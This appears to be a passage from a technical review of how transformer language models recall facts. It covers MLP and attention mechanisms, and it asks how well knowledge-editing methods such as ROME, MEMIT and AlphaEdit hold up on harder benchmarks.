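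Geva and colleagues found evidence of enrichment by converting the hidden state at the last subject token into token probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". They then collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, removed common words, and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared among the remaining words. This share, the attributes rate, rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions. Setting the outputs of ten early MLPs to zero at the last subject token cut the rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

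The attributes rate measures association more than factual accuracy. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The conversion into tokens is also least reliable in early layers, but this probably doesn't explain the whole rise, which continues into the last layers.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues checked whether any attention layer's output at the last token of the prompt favored the model's eventual answer over every other token. This happened in 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent attribute.

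These results support much of the 2022 hypothesis. MLPs retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, before the relation matters, and attention carries the information to the end of the prompt. But early MLPs also take part in the retrieval, and attention selects an attribute as well as moving it. Attention may also store some facts. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. This is weaker evidence than the knockouts because they applied the weights to the tokens' initial vectors, whereas the heads normally receive enriched ones.

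### Reading a relation with a linear map

An enriched hidden state contains many attributes, and the model has to turn it into the one that the prompt asks for. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that this step is often surprisingly simple. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they approximated everything the network does between the subject's hidden state s and the final hidden state that yields the answer with one function:

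LRE(s) = βWs + b

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. W is the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in s affects the final hidden state. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W and the constant vector b for eight example subjects and averaged the results. They added the multiplier β because W alone underestimated how far the output moves.

They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and counted how often the function gave the same next token as the full model. In 48% of the relations, the two matched for more than half of the subjects. For companies and their CEOs, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly. The function tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies.

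They also checked whether the model uses the information that the function extracts. Inverting W gives the change to s that should produce a different answer, such as turning Miles Davis's "trumpet" into "guitar". These changes worked best for relations where the function matched the model well. The function also did much worse on the subject's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, which supports the idea that early layers supply the attributes. This result doesn't show which early layers do so, or whether the attributes come from their MLPs or their attention.

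A hidden state can also contain a fact that the model leaves out of its answer. When a prompt repeated the false claim that England's capital is Oslo and then asked for the capital, GPT-J almost always answered "Oslo". Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the linear function to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the top result was the true answer 54% of the time.

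In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) investigated why some relations are so much easier to decode. In OLMo-3-7B, the linear function matched the model 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They built a separate readout from the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", which doesn't mention the relation, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear function's success. They infer that success depends largely on what the subject's state already carries. Relations with few possible answers are an exception. For example, the function could often identify a name's gender, even though names aren't known for their gender.

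Counting only the first token of each answer can make the linear function look better than it is. When the fact was which university a person attended, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

### Several contributions to one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined individual attention heads and MLPs, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8B. Each of these components adds its output to a shared hidden state, which the model converts into token scores in a nearly linear final step. The researchers could therefore calculate how much each component directly raises or lowers any token's score.

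"Summing Up the Facts" finds four sources of support for "Italy" when the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome", even when the prompt asks about something else. Others attend to the relation and promote many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs at the last token also promote many countries. The model answers "Italy" because all four sources support it, while "Rome" and "Spain" each get support from only some of them.

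Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. You add one point if the number is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, though neither test is enough by itself.

A component can therefore help produce an answer without containing the fact. A head that promotes every country makes "Italy" more likely, but it has no information about the Colosseum. Measuring the difference between the scores for "Italy" and "Spain" would hide almost all of such a head's contribution, because the head raises both. These findings also change Geva's account of extraction, because some heads extract attributes that the prompt didn't ask for, and the relation heads then help the right one score highest. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted an answer as correct if it was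 among the model's top ten tokens, so it is uncertain how much of recall works this way. They did find similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### Looking inside the lookup

None of this explains how the MLPs turn a name into a set of attributes. Neel Nanda and three colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts about how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes played. The sports were baseball, basketball and American football, and the model gave each athlete's correct sport a probability above 50%.

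They began by removing as much of the network as they could. One attention head in layer 16 was mainly responsible for reading the sport from the athlete's name. When they replaced everything from that layer onward with a linear classifier made from the head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the text before the name, along with all attention from layer 2 onward. In what remains, attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token, and five MLPs, in layers 2 to 6, look up the sport. The simplified network identified the sport correctly for 85% of athletes, and including later MLPs raised this to as much as 94%.

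For this one kind of fact, this result is stronger evidence of MLP storage than causal tracing provides, because the lookup still works with most other components removed. It also places the lookup in roughly the first fifth of the network. Removing attention in layer 0 or 1 was catastrophic, which fits the suggestion that early attention matters in Qwen models because it assembles the subject's name.

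The more ambitious goal was to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. Two experiments counted against the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and then output everything the model knows about that person. If that were right, the five MLPs would work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged recall. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about Michael Jordan, but when the researchers disabled neurons one at a time, the effects on nine facts had very little correlation with each other.

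They also considered whether the early MLPs convert each name into a unique code that later MLPs look up. A linear classifier read the sport from the hidden state more and more accurately from layer to layer, which contradicts the strict form of this idea, in which the sport can't be read until the later layers.

One neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Disabling it raised the model's average loss (a measure of prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

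The Google DeepMind team judged that they had "mostly failed" to explain the lookup at this level. They think memorized facts may have little structure to find, since knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help you learn that George Brett plays baseball. In a later comment, a team member called the results "fairly negative" and favored other approaches to interpretability, but still considered the lesson useful. The failure makes it unlikely that each fact has its own small, readable set of neurons, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that MLPs do the lookup.

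### More than one path to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues measured how many layers a single fact needs, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they found the earliest layer after which Merkel's hidden states needed no further processing for the model to answer "German". Then they searched upward from the initial vectors, skipping as many layers as possible at each step. In the skipped layers, they replaced Merkel's states with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers.

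They call the remaining layers a minimal path. When they repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the early layer they had found, they often got an alternative path.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Average layer at which it ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
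| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer at which it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The lengths count the initial vectors as a layer, so main paths in LLaMA average about five true layers. They skip only 0.7 layers on average, and two-thirds skip none. Recall in LLaMA therefore looks more like an unbroken run of early layers than the "non-contiguous" process that Hochman and colleagues describe, although their description fits Qwen well. In both models the main path ends early, as the lookup did in Pythia. Because the method keeps or skips whole layers, it can't show whether a layer's MLP or its attention is necessary for recall.

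Another of their experiments complicates the division between enrichment and extraction. They gave the upper layers only the finished state of the subject and replaced all the earlier states with those of another subject. The model then failed to give the right answer for 44.5% of the main paths in LLaMA and 56.1% in Qwen. So in many cases the answer also depends on information that leaves the subject's position before enrichment is complete.

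The alternative paths are harder to interpret. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may never use them in a normal run, and that they could be leftovers from training. Their depth also depends on the method. LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 13.93 on average when the skipped layers received another subject's states, and at layer 17.73 when they received a copy of the latest state on the path. The paths show that a model can compute a fact in more than one way, but not that it stores several complete copies. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models commonly store pretrained facts in ways specific to the task.

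Redundancy could help explain why ROME works in layers where tracing finds little effect. If several sets of layers can produce the same attribute, an edit may work in more than one of them. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a step that recall needs, whether or not the fact is stored there. But redundancy should also make some edits harder, because the unedited layers could still supply the old answer. An edit to one layer would then have to outweigh them, as Hase and colleagues suggested. Hochman and colleagues did not edit their models, so they did not test whether facts with more alternative paths are easier or harder to change.

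## What do edited models get wrong, and have newer methods fixed it?

CounterFact tests an edit on its own prompt, on paraphrases and on similar subjects. Later researchers ran harder tests, such as whether an edited model correctly answers questions about the consequences of a new fact, or still works after a thousand more edits. ROME and its successors did much worse on these. But not all of the failures are evidence against Meng and colleagues' claim about where facts are stored. Some are what we would expect if the claim were true, and one was caused by a mistake in ROME's code.

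### Consequences that don't follow

Changing one fact usually means that others must change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether they do. One of its edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table lists four things the model should then get right, with ROME's average accuracy on GPT-2 XL for each type of test:

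| Test | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 26.5% |
| Composition through the new object | Nicholas's profession is that of a sibling of Prince | 37.9% |
| Composition through another subject | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

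Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions based on facts the model could already recall, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the low scores. They also examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. Only 20% to 27% of these failures repeated the old answer. More often the model gave another wrong answer or text that didn't answer the question, such as "a mystery", so the edit had usually disrupted the related answer without updating it.

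In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on questions that depend on a chain of facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British Prime Minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. They used 3,000 cases, each with a chain of two to four facts that GPT-J could recall individually before editing. The unedited model answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. After ROME's edits, it could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly, even though it needed to get only one of three phrasings right.

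These results are better evidence about ROME than about where facts are stored. A question about Nicholas Carminowe has a different key from the one ROME edited, as did the reversed facts that Niu and colleagues tested. Chained questions are hard for another reason. If middle layers look up facts, the layers that could look up the Prime Minister's wife may already have run by the time the model has identified the Prime Minister. Writing out the steps lets those layers run again, and it raised ROME's accuracy from 7.4% to 19.9%. The unedited model may also have learned some of the combined facts directly, for example from articles about the Prime Minister's wife, and an edit to one link in the chain would leave those facts unchanged.

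Experiments on diffusion models support the idea that the choice of key matters. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited the early MLPs of LLaDA and Dream under two kinds of key, one for the subject and one for the new object. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, whereas published editors for ordinary models gained less than three points. But the method writes the reverse association explicitly, so these results don't show that the model can infer it from the original edit.

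### Damage to other facts

An edit to Prince's siblings often changed what the model said about his mother. Meng and colleagues' account predicts this, because an edit at the last token of "Prince" affects every prompt that starts with his name. ROME penalizes changes to the model's output for only one of those prompts, "Prince is a".

The measured damage that an edit does to other subjects depends on the metric. CounterFact's specificity score compares only the true object and the newly inserted one, so it may not change if an edit makes the model give a third answer.

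In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch. The standard locality score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's most probable next token stayed the same on just 76.8% of unrelated queries. When they varied how strongly MEMIT preserves old associations by a factor of 10,000, the standard score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%, while agreement on the top token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. The standard score therefore barely distinguishes edits that preserve unrelated predictions from edits that change them, although the new measure may overstate the damage, since a different next token doesn't always mean a different fact.

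They found another problem in ZsRE, a question-answering dataset that researchers often use alongside CounterFact. Before any editing, Llama 3's answers matched the reference answers on only about 33% of the questions that test specificity. For the rest, the model had no correct answer for an edit to preserve.

A shared memory with overlapping keys would produce spillover, so spillover is compatible with storage in MLPs. But it is evidence against the idea that each fact is stored separately and can be edited without affecting the others.

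Some newer editors try to control when an edit takes effect. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) gave each edit its own gate inside one MLP layer and trained the gates to open for the edited question but stay shut for other questions about the same subject. After 839 to 1,301 edits to each of three models, answers to unrelated prompts stayed the same at least 98% of the time, but the models gave the new answer to only 22% to 47% of paraphrased questions. In one edited model that Li and colleagues examined, the gates barely responded to most paraphrases.

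### Collapse after many edits

In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to make one edit after another to models, and found that forgetting came in two phases. The models gradually lost earlier edits and some of their general abilities, and then their performance collapsed abruptly.

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024), a second paper by Gupta and colleagues, showed that certain single edits broke a model because of an error in Meng and colleagues' code. ROME's formula requires the same averaged key k* throughout, but the code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. The formula's denominator, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, is always positive when both keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, which makes the weight change very large. Using the same key throughout eliminated the sudden collapses.

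The gradual damage has a different cause. When an editor such as MEMIT adds facts one at a time, it protects a sample of the model's original associations but not its earlier edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the size of the edited matrix after t edits, assuming that the keys and the required changes stay bounded. The limit grows in proportion to t if the editor doesn't protect earlier edits, and with log t if it does. If the editor solves for all the edits together, the limit doesn't grow with t. Upper limits don't prove that a matrix must grow, but the amount of growth in the paper's experiments followed the same order. Language ability tended to fall as the weights grew.

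Their solution makes one-at-a-time editing give the same result as a single batch. After j edits, the total change to the original matrix W₀ is

Δⱼ = BⱼAⱼ⁻¹, where Aⱼ = λ₁Σkᵢkᵢᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and Bⱼ = λ₁Σ(vᵢ − W₀kᵢ)kᵢᵀ

The sums run over all edits so far, K₀ contains the original keys, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between new and old facts. Each new edit adds one term to each sum, so the editor can update the solution without storing every earlier edit. The result matches batch editing exactly only if changes in one layer don't affect the targets in the next, but in MEMIT's usual procedure they do.

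After 10,000 separate edits to Qwen3-8B, 91.3% of them still worked, and accuracy on a sentiment test was 81.5%, down from 83.0% after the first 1,000. Only 49.0% of the edits worked on paraphrases, but this rate was already low after 1,000 edits, at 54.4%. The same layers can therefore hold thousands of edits when the editor accounts for all of them together. Collapse is mainly evidence about how editors calculate weight changes, and only weak evidence about where the original facts were stored.

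In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the wider damage. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. The facts stated which entity was one to four steps from another in each direction. The model's internal representations also formed rings, which let it answer questions it had never seen.

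ROME's edits distorted these rings. Accuracy on other facts fell by about two points when an edit moved an entity's neighbor by one step, and by about 67 points when it moved the neighbor by two. Nishi and colleagues measured distortion as the relative change in distances between all pairs of entities. Among edits meant to correct the model's errors, distortion explained about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). Similarly, when they used MEMIT to change the order of the months in Llama 3, larger changes distorted the ring of months more, and the model did worse on a general reasoning test.

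They attribute the damage to the "entangled, compressed" way that models store facts. The artificial world probably exaggerates the damage, because every fact there constrains many others, unlike the athletes' sports that Pythia had memorized. But where facts do constrain each other, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are stored so that an editor can change one at a time.

### Deleted facts that remain

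Some people want to remove facts from a model, such as private information. In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether ROME-style edits can do this. They edited GPT-J to stop it giving a certain answer, then tried to recover that answer from the edited model, and succeeded 38% of the time. Traces of the answer could remain inside the network, and an edit made for one wording of a question didn't always work for other wordings.

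This failure bears more directly on location than the others do. The recovery rate shows that an edit can change a model's answer without removing the information behind it. Because ROME only suppresses the old answer, the association could survive in the edited weights, in other layers, or in both. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found make other layers a real possibility, but the recovery rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

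### Does AlphaEdit solve the problem?

ROME and MEMIT discourage changes to existing associations. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, tries to prevent them. It starts with a sample of keys K₀ for the knowledge it should preserve and looks for directions that these keys don't use. These are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are close to zero. If U₀ has these eigenvectors as its columns, then P = U₀U₀ᵀ projects any vector onto the unused directions, so PK₀ ≈ 0. AlphaEdit restricts each weight change to the form ΔP, which gives

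(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

The outputs for the protected keys therefore stay almost the same, but other keys have no such guarantee. Suppose AlphaEdit protects the similar subject's key, (0.8,0.6), in the earlier two-dimensional example. The only unused direction is then (−0.6,0.8). The edit can still send (1,0) to (0,2), and (0.8,0.6) now keeps its output. But the unrelated key (0,1), whose output ROME didn't change, now goes to about (1.33,−1.67). Real models have thousands of dimensions, which gives an edit more room, but the same trade-off can occur.

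Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and continued them to 10,000 edits, adding facts in batches of 100. For up to 2,000 edits, they reproduced the main scores closely. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact, where 50% is what a model would score by guessing between the old and new answers:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
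|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

Oddly, all four models fell to almost the same score at 5,000 edits, and GPT-J then recovered. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. Adding facts one at a time appears to be even harder. In experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B after about 2,000 edits.

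Even after 2,000 edits, specificity on Llama-3-8B had fallen from 89.5% to 69.0%, so knowledge outside the protected sample did change. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit preserved the top token on 71.2% of unrelated queries, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT. The edited models in the reproduction also often wrote incoherent text, though a bug in the released text-generation code may partly explain this.

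AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but reached only 45.3% efficacy on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, which the editor's calculations ignore. Efficacy was also low on Phi-3, at 48.9%, but the unedited model already preferred the false answer 46.4% of the time, so the test may not have measured its knowledge properly. Neither result is good evidence that these models store facts somewhere else.

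AlphaEdit and MEMIT usually edit the early-to-middle MLPs that causal tracing helped identify. Liu, Liu and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 as evidence that editing MLPs or attention in deeper layers can work better. If that holds up, the place where tracing locates a fact is an even weaker guide to where to edit it. But it wouldn't show that facts are stored in the deeper layers, just as ROME's success didn't show that they are stored in the middle ones.

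### Performance on ordinary questions

Many editing benchmarks are easier than real use. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editors on QAEdit, a benchmark built from ordinary question-answering datasets, and had the models write complete answers. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, whereas earlier evaluations reported rates well above 90%.

One reason is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while testing the later ones. A model given "Massachusetts" is likely to continue with "Institute of Technology" whether or not it knows where someone works. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that such a score can depend little on knowledge. Before any editing, Llama 3 got 40.6% of tokens right on the ZsRE questions where its own answer agreed with the reference, and 37.6% where it did not.

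QAEdit lowers the estimate of how well editing works, but it doesn't test where facts are stored. Newer methods still have trouble with QAEdit. When Guo and colleagues used their two-key editor on questions the models had answered wrongly, 32.5% of LLaDA's answers and 44.6% of Dream's became at least partly correct.

### Keeping new facts outside the weights

An alternative is to leave the weights unchanged. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which stores new facts as sentences in an external memory. The model breaks a question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. A search tool then retrieves the most relevant stored fact, and the model revises its draft if the fact contradicts it.

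Using MeLLo with the edits for one question in memory, GPT-J answered 38.9% of MQuAKE's chained questions. After MEMIT's edits, it answered 11.8% when it also wrote out its reasoning. With the edits for all 3,000 questions applied at once, accuracy fell to 14.2% with MeLLo and 5.4% with MEMIT. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, still answered 30.9% with MeLLo at that scale. GPT-J can therefore reason with a new fact more often than its scores after weight edits suggest, at least when it sees the fact as text and works through the question in steps.
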